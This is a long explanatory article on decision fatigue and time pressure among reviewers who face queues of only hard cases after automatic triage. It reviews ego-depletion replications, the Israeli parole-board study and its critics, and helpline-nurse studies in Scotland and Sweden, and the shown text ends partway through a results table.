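# Decision fatigue and time pressure when every case in a queue is difficult

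## Tiredness, haste and difficulty: three ways a queue of hard cases can go wrong

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse, or more reliant on an easy default. Researchers have looked for it in law, medicine and finance among reviewers, meaning people who decide cases one after another, such as judges, nurses and radiologists. Many reviewers also work under time pressure, with less time for a case than they would otherwise take. Automatic triage changes both problems because software decides or sets aside some of the cases, usually the easy ones, and sends the rest to people.

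In an imaginary council office that decides claims for help with rent, each reviewer has a throughput target (the number of cases to finish in a given time) of 40 files a day. The case mix, meaning the shares of easy and hard cases, is 30 easy files to 10 hard ones. An easy file takes four minutes and a hard one takes thirty, so the day's files take 120 plus 300 minutes, or seven hours. This makes the time allotment, the time a reviewer gets for one case, ten and a half minutes. Every hard file takes longer than that, but reviewers manage because they finish the easy files early and spend the saved minutes on the hard ones.

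Then the office buys software that decides the easy files, and all 40 files on the reviewer's desk are hard. At thirty minutes each, they would take twenty hours. If her target stays at 40, she has ten and a half minutes for each file instead of thirty. If her manager cuts the target to 14, she has thirty minutes for each file again, but she spends all seven hours on hard files instead of five, with no easy ones in between.

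Suppose even that does not affect her, and she still gets one easy file in a hundred and one hard file in ten wrong. Her manager will see her error rate rise from about 3 per cent (1.3 mistakes in 40 files) to 10 per cent, because every file is now hard.

### What each cause would leave in the records

If fatigue builds up over a shift and causes mistakes, cases of the same difficulty should go wrong more often late in the shift than early, and the error rate should fall after a break. Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue, though. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline and did not use this measure, which was popular in earlier work, because the mix of patients changes with the hour. Case order can also mislead, and Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry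 judge effect revisited*, raised that doubt about the best-known study in the field, on Israeli parole boards.

Haste, unlike tiredness, should affect the first case of the day as much as the last, and errors should rise or fall when the time allotted per case changes. The loss of accuracy from deciding faster is called the speed-accuracy trade-off, and experimenters can produce it by setting deadlines. It is harder to see in an office's own records because reviewers tend to spend longer on hard cases. The slow decisions may well be the bad ones, which can make it look as though speed improves accuracy. Better evidence comes from offices that changed the time allotted while the cases stayed the same.

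Pace is also an uncertain sign of tiredness. Andersson and colleagues point out that a tired nurse might end a call sooner because she gathers less information, or later because she takes longer to get each piece.

When difficulty is the cause, errors recur in the same files regardless of the time of day, how tired the reviewer is, or how much time is allowed. An office can detect this pattern only by giving some files to several reviewers at different hours. This costs money, so an office that has just bought software to save money may not want to do it.

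### Hard cases that time helps, and hard cases it does not

An effortful case is a hard case that more time would help a reviewer decide correctly. In the rent office, it might be a claimant who has three part-time jobs, one paid weekly, one fortnightly and one monthly, and who moved house halfway through the period. The file holds everything needed to calculate the right figure. A reviewer will work it out given half an hour, but will guess at some part of it if given only ten minutes.

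An ambiguous case is a hard case whose evidence leaves competent reviewers divided however long they look at it. Suppose a couple can claim less than two flatmates, and the two claimants share a flat, split the bills, go on holiday together and keep separate bank accounts. Two experienced reviewers could spend an afternoon on the file and still disagree about whether the claimants are a couple.

Extra time helps only with effortful cases. For an ambiguous case, like that of the people in the flat, the office would do better to write a sharper rule or ask for a second opinion. Errors are also harder to define in ambiguous cases, since an office that scores its reviewers against a senior colleague's verdict will count honest disagreement as a mistake. A file that seems ambiguous after ten minutes may turn out to be merely effortful after thirty, so a hurried office will probably overestimate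 how much of its queue is a matter of opinion.

### Where decision fatigue came from

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, a theory that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. It holds that self-control uses up a limited resource, so resisting one impulse should leave less for the next. *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues, 2008) extended the theory to choosing. In one of its experiments, with 30 students, some made 292 choices among products such as T-shirts, candles and shampoos, while the others only rated such products. Each student was then given 20 small cups of a vinegary orange drink and earned a nickel for every ounce they drank. Those who had only rated products drank 7.7 ounces on average, and those who had made choices drank 2.1.

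That paper's running title is "Decision fatigue impairs self-regulation". Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, calls decision fatigue "old wine in a new bottle" because he regards it as ego depletion under another name.

The vinegar experiment measured how much of a nasty drink people would swallow after choosing, but not whether their next choices were worse, which is what the rent office would want to know. It is also unclear whether the choosers were tired. In the same team's pilot study, which used a shorter list, people who chose reported no more fatigue than people who rated.

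*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the two-task design that most depletion research follows. One group begins with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The other group does a version without the conflict. Both groups then do the same second task, which also needs self-control, and the experimenter compares their scores. The effect is usually measured as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the rested group scores higher than about 73 per cent of the depleted group when d is 0.62, and higher than 50 per cent when d is zero.

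The field believed the figure of 0.62 for some years. It came from a meta-analysis, a pooling of published results, that covered 83 studies and 198 separate tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. Another team then found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the pool. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), discussing their own earlier analysis in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that the effect was close to zero once that team had corrected for the missing studies.

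### The replications

A meta-analysis can only estimate the effect of missing studies, so researchers repeated the experiment in 23 laboratories, using a method fixed in advance. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) combined the results from 2,141 people in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* and found an effect size (d) of 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

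Defenders of the theory objected to the first task, in which people crossed out the letter "e" in a text. In the original version, people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it under complicated new rules, on a page that was hard to read. Dang (2016) argued in a commentary that the replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit, so people had little to override.

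Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to answer this kind of complaint in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Vohs and Schmeichel had both worked on the vinegar study, and they asked depletion researchers to nominate the tasks. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters, this time with the habit included, and then traced geometric figures until they gave up. Most of the figures were impossible to trace as instructed. In 16 other laboratories, people wrote a story for five minutes, with some told to avoid any word containing "a" or "n", and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

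Across 3,531 people, the effect was again close to zero. The planned analysis gave a d of 0.06, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one of around 0.3. That analysis excluded 30 per cent of the participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone included, d rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, which may mean the effect is real but tiny. In the figure-tracing task, the depleted group gave up 27 seconds sooner, after about sixteen and a half minutes instead of seventeen. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), a separate project with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, reported a d of 0.10.

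The newest result comes from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which used a much longer first task. For 30 to 40 minutes, people did an antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a flash that naturally draws the eye, and then took a test of holding back a habitual response. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the paper reports a d between 0.31 and 0.35, with hardly any variation between samples. That is about half the effect size in the old meta-analysis and several times the size found with short tasks.

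Whether this evidence rescues the theory depends partly on the original claim, which was that a few minutes of self-control would noticeably drain a resource. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the new evidence but thinks that an effect needing so much sustained work is ordinary mental exhaustion. That reading fits the pattern across the replications better than the original theory does. It is also more relevant to an office, where people work for hours.

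### Effort as a cost

Another explanation for why people slacken does not assume that they run out of some resource. Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, start from the fact that a mind busy with one task cannot fully attend to others. Concentrating therefore means giving up the value of whatever else the person could be thinking about. In their model, the feeling of effort is a running estimate of that lost value. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity under simulated workday conditions, explains that daydreaming is always one of the alternatives, and its reward is immediate. When a task goes on and on for a fixed reward, continuing becomes less worthwhile, and the person feels tired and makes less effort.

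People behave as if mental effort made a reward worth less. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured this effect by how much people marked down a sum of money when earning it meant doing a harder task. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) argues that the feeling of effort is not itself the signal of this lost value, but the prediction for reviewers requires only that effort lowers a reward's value to them.

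That prediction concerns the default decision, the choice that takes least effort or risk, such as refusing a request or referring a patient onward. Andersson and colleagues derive it from rational inattention theory, a branch of economics in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the trouble. In the theory's standard formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to

h × e^(v/λ)

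where h is how often the reviewer makes that choice in general, v is how good it is in the case at hand, and λ is the cost of information. When λ is small, the facts of the case dominate. When λ is large, the exponent shrinks towards zero and habit takes over.

In an invented example that holds habits fixed for simplicity, a reviewer refuses 70 per cent of claims overall, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. When λ is 0.25, she grants 96 per cent of deserving claims and refuses 99 per cent of undeserving ones. When λ rises to 1, those figures fall to 54 and 86 per cent. Most of the new mistakes are refusals, and they occur without any mental resource being depleted.

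Ego depletion and the theory that people weigh effort against its benefits also suggest different remedies. On a simple reading of ego depletion, a depleted reviewer needs rest. If she is instead weighing effort against its benefits, a file that matters enough to her should still get her full attention at the end of the day.

A throughput target can raise λ even for a fresh reviewer, because every extra minute on one file is taken from the next. A rise in refusals is therefore not by itself a sign of fatigue. Anyone looking for this drift in real records also has to say in advance what the default is. For a nurse, it could be her own most common rating or the most cautious one. Andersson and colleagues complain that in much of this literature the expected direction is seldom obvious beforehand but easy to explain afterwards.

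### Why people at work may tire all the same

Despite the failed replications, a reviewer's tenth hard file may still be riskier than her first. The first tasks in the 2021 test by Vohs and colleagues lasted between five and fifteen minutes and barely tired anyone. On a scale from 1 to 7, the depleted group rated its fatigue at 3.3 and the comparison group at 2.9. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who felt more tired. The experiment can help test whether a mental resource drains quickly, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of seven hours of rent claims. Glöckner, who is sceptical of the parole findings, allows that exhaustion may be stronger in real life than in the laboratory.

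Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, found that long stretches of demanding work left people fatigued, with patterns resembling sleep in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and restraint. The same people then behaved more aggressively in economic games. Separate evidence is needed to show that this fatigue also leads to errors on case files.

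Professionals may also tire without their work getting worse. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes a model by the psychologist Hockey in which people who think a task is important enough can keep up their performance by trying harder, though with more discomfort. A reviewer could be exhausted by four o'clock and still decide as well as she did at nine, so her fatigue would not show up in her error rate.

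## Parole boards in Israel: the study, its critics and the new data of 2025

The best-known evidence that professionals drift towards a default decision as they work through a queue comes from Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that parole judges approved about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65 per cent. Critics soon offered explanations that did not depend on fatigue, and in 2025 two of the three researchers published new data from the same setting.

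### Eight judges over 50 days

The study covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. They sat on two boards that served four large prisons and handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. Nearly four in five requests in the study were for parole. The others came from parolees who wanted easier terms, such as the removal of a tracking device, or from prisoners who wanted a change to their imprisonment, such as a move to another prison.

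A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. On average, judges decided 7.8 cases before the snack and 11.4 between the snack and lunch. At six minutes each, the first two sessions included about 47 and 68 minutes of deliberation, though the sessions lasted longer. On those averages, only three or four cases were left for the afternoon.

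Danziger and colleagues treated refusal as the default because it leaves the prisoner where he is. They also found signs that refusing was less work. Approvals took 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, and the written verdicts were about 90 words long for approvals and 47 for refusals.

To check that differences between prisoners did not explain the fall in approvals, the researchers used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of approval (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). They compared each judge's decisions only with that judge's other decisions. They also controlled for the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available after release. With these factors held constant, each further decision in the day lowered the odds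 of approval by about 7.5 per cent. Some cases just after a break had an extra advantage. The first case after lunch had about 18 times the odds of approval of cases later in the afternoon, but the third had no advantage.

Judges who had approved a larger share of requests so far were more likely to approve the next one. This counts against another possible explanation, that judges have a rough daily quota of approvals in mind and turn strict once they have filled it. All eight judges approved more at the start of a session than at the end.

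The researchers were cautious about the cause because they had not measured tiredness, hunger or mood. Every break was a meal, so they could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest. When they analysed the number of cases and the minutes since the break together, only the number of cases mattered. This hints that making decisions wore the judges down more than the passing of time did, but the number of cases and the time rose together so closely that the data can hardly separate their effects.

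### What counted as a refusal, and how far approvals fell

Judges turned down 64.2 per cent of requests in this count, but 48.4 per cent of the rulings counted as refusals were postponements, usually of about a month. The 1,112 rulings were therefore roughly 398 approvals, 368 refusals and 346 postponements. Danziger and colleagues grouped postponements with refusals because a postponement also keeps the prisoner in prison for the time being.

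That is a fair description of the outcome for the prisoner, but a less reliable sign that the judge took the easy way out, because a judge may postpone a hearing when the file is not ready. Delay is a familiar part of Israeli parole. For *Long Road to Freedom*, Timor and Elisha (2021) watched hearings and interviewed board members to find out what delays the release of eligible prisoners.

The famous fall "to nearly zero" also depends on a few cases. It appears in a graph of approval rates by position in the session, and few sessions lasted long enough to supply the later positions. The graph omits the last 5 per cent of the data from each session for this reason, but its last points are still based on small numbers of cases.

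Another chart in the same paper compares the first three cases of a session with the last three, for male prisoners who had a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison term. Judges approved between 52 and 63 per cent of the early cases and between 9 and 27 per cent of the late ones, depending on how long the men had served. Some of these groups also had fewer than 20 cases. A fall from about 60 to about 20 per cent is still very large, but it is easier to believe than a fall from 65 per cent to zero.

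### Prisoners without lawyers

Later in 2011, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard published a letter, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, in the same journal. They had talked informally with people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. The people they interviewed also said that a board might try to finish a set of cases, such as all those from one prison, before taking a break.

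This alone could produce a saw-tooth curve. Suppose a judge who never tires approves 50 per cent of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 20 per cent from those without. If she hears the prisoners with lawyers first in every session, her approval rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent before the break and returns to 50 after it.

Danziger and colleagues had instead reported that the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the hearings, and they left by another door. In a survey, neither lawyers nor board members knew that position in the queue made a difference, so it is unlikely that lawyers were competing for the slot after lunch. This account does not explain where a prisoner without a lawyer would be placed.

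The researchers' reply, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions persist*, reports that the downward trend remained after controlling for whether a lawyer represented the prisoner. Glöckner points out that it does not report whether the trend was as steep as before, and he doubts that it was. He also worries more generally that if an analysis records a factor such as the severity of a crime only in rough categories, differences within each category can still affect the result. He could not check any of this in the original records, because although the researchers were willing to share the records, the people who had given them access did not allow it.

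### A judge who never tires but watches the clock

Glöckner's own explanation concerns when judges take breaks. Danziger and colleagues had shown that the facts of the case just decided did not predict a break, and argued that a judge could not pick a convenient moment for one because she knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner asked what would happen if she could guess even roughly how long the next case would take, for example from the thickness of the file.

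He simulated 10,000 cases in random order and made 36 per cent of them deserve approval, the same share as in the real data. He drew each case's length at random around the real averages, 7.37 minutes for approvals and 5.21 for refusals. The simulated judge makes no mistakes and never tires. She works in sessions of 60 minutes, and if the next case would run past the limit, she takes her break and hears that case first when she returns.

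Early in the session this rule changes nothing, because almost any case fits. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of approvals are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of refusals. The share of approvals among the cases she can still hear is then

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

so about 13 per cent of the cases that fit are approvals instead of 36 per cent. The table extends the same calculation to other times, using Glöckner's assumption that lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes.

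| Minutes left before the break | Approvals that fit | Refusals that fit | Share of approvals among cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | almost all | almost all | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The judge in this table gives every prisoner the decision he deserves. Her approval rate falls before the break only because prisoners who deserve approval tend to have longer cases, and she has moved those to the next session. That session therefore opens with an above-average approval rate, about 45 per cent in the simulation.

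The graph in the 2011 paper shows approval rates by position in the session rather than by minutes left, which introduces a related distortion that Glöckner calls selective dropout. Refusals take less time than approvals, so a session with many refusals has room for more cases. In most sessions that reach a twelfth or thirteenth case, the judge has therefore mostly refused, and approval rates at those positions look low even if no judge's standards have changed.

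Danziger and colleagues left out the last 5 per cent of each session to avoid data points based on a handful of cases, but when Glöckner did the same to his simulated rulings, the fall became steeper.

Glöckner also simulated a judge who cannot predict how long the next case will take and stops once a case has run past the limit. With all the cases included, the false trend disappeared. But the case that runs past the limit is more likely to be long, and so more likely to be an approval, which means that leaving out the last 5 per cent removes approvals from the ends of sessions. When he left them out and also allowed neighbouring rulings to resemble each other slightly, approvals fell by roughly 15 percentage points, even though the simulated judge could not predict case lengths and did not tire.

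### How much the simulation explains

The simulation shows that a tireless judge could produce much of the pattern, but not that the Israeli judges produced it this way. Glöckner concedes that foresight is a strong assumption. His curve also starts at about 45 per cent, well below the real 65. The high rate at the start of the day is especially hard for him to explain, because the judge would have to put off long cases until another day, perhaps to be heard by a different board. He estimates that time management accounts for a fall of 15 to 45 points.

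The true figure may be towards the lower end, because the bell curve in the table is too narrow. Real cases varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of about five minutes. Glöckner also tried a skewed distribution, which he considers more realistic. With his settings, about 38 per cent of approvals and 55 per cent of refusals would fit into the last five minutes. Approvals would then make up about 28 per cent of the cases that fit, not 13. He reports that both versions lead to similar conclusions, but a judge facing such varied cases would sort them much less sharply by length.

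The size of the original effect is a separate reason to doubt that tiredness caused all of it. Glöckner takes a fall from 65 to 5 per cent and calculates the odds at each end. They are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, at the start and 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, at the end, a ratio of about 35. A standard formula turns such a ratio into d, the measure used in the ego-depletion experiments, by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π:

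d = ln(35) × √3/π ≈ 1.96

The large replications of ego depletion found effects close to zero, and even long, demanding tasks produced a d of only about 0.3. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017), an experimental psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, compares the parole result with effects from across psychology. The largest of these, with a d of 2.26, was that psychological ratings are reliable, which is close to true by definition. Lakens concludes that no plausible psychological mechanism could produce an effect as large as the parole result, and that the finding should be dismissed unless someone can explain its size.

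Lakens is right that tiredness alone could not produce an effect this large. But d = 1.96 compares the two ends of a curve, and the far end is based on few cases. Comparing the first three cases with the last three, with favourable rulings in about 60 and 20 per cent, gives a d of about 1. If some of that difference comes from prisoners without lawyers and some from judges considering the time left, the remainder could be an effect of tiredness of ordinary size. Dismissing the whole finding would also dismiss that remainder, and the 2011 data cannot show how large it is.

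### New rulings from the same setting

For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data by hand from case files of 2005, 2006 and 2008 to find out whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. Judges do not release people at random, so a simple comparison of released and unreleased prisoners would be misleading. A prisoner's place in the queue can serve as a kind of lottery if it is a matter of luck and also affects his chance of parole, so the researchers had to show that both were true.

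The researchers began with 2,360 cases from nine judges. They removed 779 that judges had postponed for administrative reasons, 91 that the two sides had settled beforehand and 454 that were not new parole requests. After further exclusions, mainly for missing or contradictory records and very long prison sentences, 804 rulings remained. Judges granted parole in 58 per cent of them.

The approval rate again fell with distance from the last break, from about 60 per cent to around 30. With the prisoners' characteristics and each judge's habits held constant, each place further back in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance of approval by 1.38 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0. Meier and colleagues suggest that the fall may be smaller than in 2011 partly because they kept the last 5 per cent of cases.

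At 1.38 points per place, a prisoner's chances would take more than twenty places to fall by 30 points, and few sessions were that long. For most of the judges, the middle position was the fourth or fifth, where a prisoner's chances were about five points lower than those of the first in line. Over ten places they fall by about 14 points, which corresponds to a d of about 0.3. That is close to the effect of long, demanding tasks in the laboratory, so the objection that the effect is impossibly large no longer applies.

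The share of postponed cases also rose with position in the session, and the new study does not settle why. Tired judges might postpone because it is the easiest choice, but incomplete files might also come up late in the session. Counting postponements as refusals left the estimates for reoffending within the margin of error of the main ones.

### Testing the lawyers and the clock

The 2011 letter was right about lawyers. Of the 12 characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked, only having a lawyer changed noticeably with position. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than those heard later. Prisoners with a lawyer were also 18 points more likely to get parole, even after the researchers allowed for the other facts in the file.

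If 17 more prisoners in every hundred have lawyers in the early group, and having a lawyer is associated with an approval rate 18 points higher, the early group's approval rate should be about three points higher (0.17 × 18). That is too small to explain most of a fall from 60 to 30 per cent.

The researchers' own tests also suggest that a shortage of lawyers late in the session does not explain the results. When they weighted the cases so that early and late prisoners were about equally likely to have a lawyer, the results hardly changed. They then looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers and found that later prisoners did worse in both groups. This test is more convincing, because differences in who had a lawyer cannot explain a decline within either group. Adjusting for how many cases each lawyer handled also made little difference.

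The tests of Glöckner's explanation are good but less decisive. If judges save long cases for after the break, cases should be longer at the start of a session than at the end. Meier and colleagues found no such difference, but their margin of error is wide enough to allow a fall of about two minutes over eight positions. That is about the difference in length between an average approval and an average refusal in the 2011 study.

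They also repeated the analysis without the last five minutes of each session, when a judge who watches the clock should do most of her sorting, and the effect was about as large as before. The effect also remained when they measured minutes since the break instead of a case's position, which Glöckner's account has trouble explaining. It became smaller but was still substantial when they left out the first three cases or the last three. Time management may therefore contribute to the trend, but it probably does not produce all of it.

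It is harder to be sure that a case's position in the queue was a matter of chance. Danziger and colleagues wrote in 2011 that lawyers' arrival times set the order. According to officials cited in the 2025 paper, the Israel Prison Service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were stuck in traffic. Perhaps both happened, or practice differed from day to day. But the differing accounts, from overlapping teams, are a reason to be less confident that anyone has established how the queue formed.

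Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso worked on both studies, so the second dataset is not an independent replication. Outsiders also cannot easily check it, because the researchers promised the courts that they would not distribute the files. The shared authorship is no reason to reject the new results, particularly since they show a smaller effect than the original study did and confirm part of the critics' case.

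### Whether the judges were avoiding effort

Even if position affects rulings, judges may not be refusing parole to save effort. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, note that Danziger and colleagues proposed this explanation without testing it. According to Meier and colleagues' description of an earlier version of the paper, Daljord and his co-authors reproduced the main patterns in the original data and also found that prisoners' characteristics were not linked to their position. But at any given position, a judge was more likely to grant parole if she had just granted it to the previous prisoner, which did not fit their model of a tired judge who falls back on the status quo.

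In the data, judges were more likely to approve a request after an approval than after a refusal. This is the opposite of what we would expect if effort tired them, because approvals take longer than refusals and so should leave a judge slightly more inclined to refuse the next request. A passing good mood could produce this pattern, and so could similarities between neighbouring cases, perhaps because the prisoners came from the same prison. Daljord and colleagues could not test other explanations such as anger, hunger or a different form of fatigue.

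Evidence from other courts does not point to a general rule. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues, which found that asylum judges deciding up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to applicants whose cases came early, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. Fatigue may not have had time to build up over so few cases, or the judges may have been comparing each applicant with the one before. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found signs among asylum judges of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. This belief makes an approval less likely after other approvals, but in the Israeli data approvals tended to follow approvals.

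Lost sleep is a simpler test of tiredness because it does not depend on which cases a judge hears at what hour. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) studied the change to summer time, when people lose sleep, and found that sleepy judges ruled more harshly. That supports the idea that tired judges are stricter, but it does not test the effect of making many decisions in a row. Meier and colleagues also mention a 2018 study in which Norris found that judges ruled less consistently when their workload was high. Haste could explain that as easily as fatigue.

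### Whether the late refusals were wrong

The parole results so far measure how often judges approved requests, not how often they were right, because nobody has an independent record of which prisoners deserved release. A judge who approves 60 per cent of requests in the morning and 45 per cent before lunch has been inconsistent, and prisoners have reason to complain. But she might have been too generous early on, too strict later, or wrong in different ways at both times.

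The figures on reoffending come closest to measuring how accurate the boards' decisions were. In the new data, 42 per cent of prisoners later returned to prison, and each place further back in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning by about one percentage point. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release made prisoners less likely to return. If so, many of the extra refusals late in a session harmed the public as well as the prisoners.

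The estimated benefit is surprisingly large, though. Parole lowered a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by an estimated 64 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 13 to 115. In a simple comparison of the same data, 37 per cent of released prisoners returned, compared with 50 per cent of those who served their full term, a gap of only 13 points. The authors reply that their estimate applies to borderline prisoners, who may gain more from release than others.

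A less welcome possibility is that prisoners at the back of the queue were worse risks in ways the files did not record. They would then be more likely to be denied parole and to reoffend, whether or not the judge was tired. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain away their results. That makes the possibility less likely, but the calculation assumes that the recorded facts are a good guide to the unrecorded ones.

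Even if the estimate is right, it mainly concerns how many prisoners a board should release. A board could release too few people and still choose the right ones to release first. An office worried about tired reviewers also needs to know whether they become worse at telling a strong case from a weak one, and neither parole study tested that.

The boards' cases also differed from a queue after automatic triage because no software had removed the easy ones. Cases took six minutes on average, so many were probably quick to decide. The closest comparison by difficulty comes from the new data, in which a case's position mattered more for prisoners with more earlier prison terms, longer sentences and worse behaviour. Their cases may have been harder to decide, so that a judge's state of mind had more influence, or their requests may just have been weaker.

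A queue of only hard cases would also change how people respond to the time left before a break. The judge in Glöckner's simulation can fill her last five minutes with a short refusal. In the imaginary rent office, every remaining file takes half an hour, so a reviewer with five minutes left before lunch has no short file to pick. She can start a file and leave it unfinished, go to lunch early, or rush.

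## Nurses on medical helplines in Scotland and Sweden: two tests with opposite results

Medical helplines are a better place than courtrooms to look for decision fatigue. A nurse does not know who is calling, or why, until she answers, whereas a parole judge may be able to guess from the thickness of a file how long the next case will take and time her break to suit. A team in Scotland found that helpline nurses became more cautious the longer they had gone without a break. A team in Sweden looked for a similar change in a much larger set of calls and did not find it.

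### More same-day referrals before a break

*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,948 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's national helpline. The calls came from a study of stress at work between 2008 and 2010, to which each nurse contributed two full shifts.

An NHS 24 nurse listens to the caller's symptoms and decides where the caller should go and how soon. The researchers treated an urgent referral to another health professional within 12 hours, from an ambulance to a visit to the family doctor, as the default decision. This is the safest choice for the caller and is easier for the nurse, who does not have to explain how to manage the problem at home and can leave the final judgement to somebody else. Nurses chose it in 78 per cent of the calls.

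The odds of a same-day referral rose by 20.5 per cent with each hour since the nurse's last break. Breaks were 2.14 hours apart on average, so the odds rose by about 49 per cent from one break to the next (1.205^2.14 ≈ 1.49). In the researchers' model, the probability of a same-day referral rose from 75.4 per cent just after a break to 82.0 per cent just before the next one, which is between six and seven extra referrals in every hundred calls.

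In a separate analysis that counted calls instead of hours, the odds rose by 5.5 per cent with each call. The average stretch contained only 4.35 incoming calls, which implies a smaller total rise of about 26 per cent.

The number of hours or calls since the start of the shift made no difference. Allan and colleagues concluded that a helpline could keep nurses' decisions consistent by giving them frequent short breaks, without shortening their shifts. They acknowledge that they observed when nurses took breaks but did not assign the breaks.

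### What happens when the lines are busy

The way NHS 24 handles busy periods suggests another explanation. When too many people call at once, the service puts urgent callers through first, and nurses ring the others back later. Allan and colleagues left out 1,282 of these return calls because a nurse who makes one already knows it is probably not urgent. That was sensible, but it means the remaining incoming calls from busy periods were probably more urgent than usual.

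Nurses also have fewer gaps between calls during busy periods, and the researchers counted any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break. Long runs of calls without a break would therefore tend to happen when callers were sicker.

Suppose nurses refer 74 per cent of callers on quiet evenings, when they take three calls between breaks, and 84 per cent on busy evenings, when they take eight. If quiet and busy runs of calls are equally common, the referral rate is 79 per cent for the first three calls after a break and 84 per cent for the fourth to the eighth. The rate rises even though no nurse has tired, because only the busy runs continue past the third call. The selective dropout that Glöckner described distorted the parole curve in the same way.

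The Scottish analysis adjusted for the hour of the day, which accounts for hours that are busy every day but not for an unusually busy day. The researchers did not adjust for how busy the service was at the time of each call, so some of the rise may come from the callers.

### A plan fixed in advance

The Swedish study was a registered report, which means a journal's reviewers approved its hypotheses and methods before the researchers could see the data. Andersson and colleagues first explored 203,100 older calls to 1177, the national helpline, to find fair ways of comparing tired and rested nurses. They then wrote exact rules for a new set of calls, and the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

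The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at three of the helpline's 21 regional centres in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. Only a small part of the data was suitable for the main tests, the largest of which used 9,648 calls.

When a Swedish nurse becomes free, a computer assigns her the caller at the front of the queue. Two nurses who become free at about the same time therefore draw from the same pool of callers, even if one is hours into her shift and the other has just started. The mix of callers changes over the day, so the researchers compared only calls that nurses took at around the same time.

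The main comparison was between nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The other comparison was between calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only busy stretches in which a nurse took at least five calls before the break and five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls.

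For each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to be seen, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating they most often gave to that type of call, such as chest pain. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent on average, because sending someone to be seen quickly is safe and means asking fewer questions.

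The table gives the results of the four tests. A positive difference means that the nurses expected to be more tired behaved as predicted.

| Comparison | What the test measured | Calls | Difference | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Odds of giving the personal default | 6,158 | +7% | −6% to +20% | 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Average urgency, in steps on the scale | 9,648 | +0.07 | 0.00 to +0.14 | 22 |
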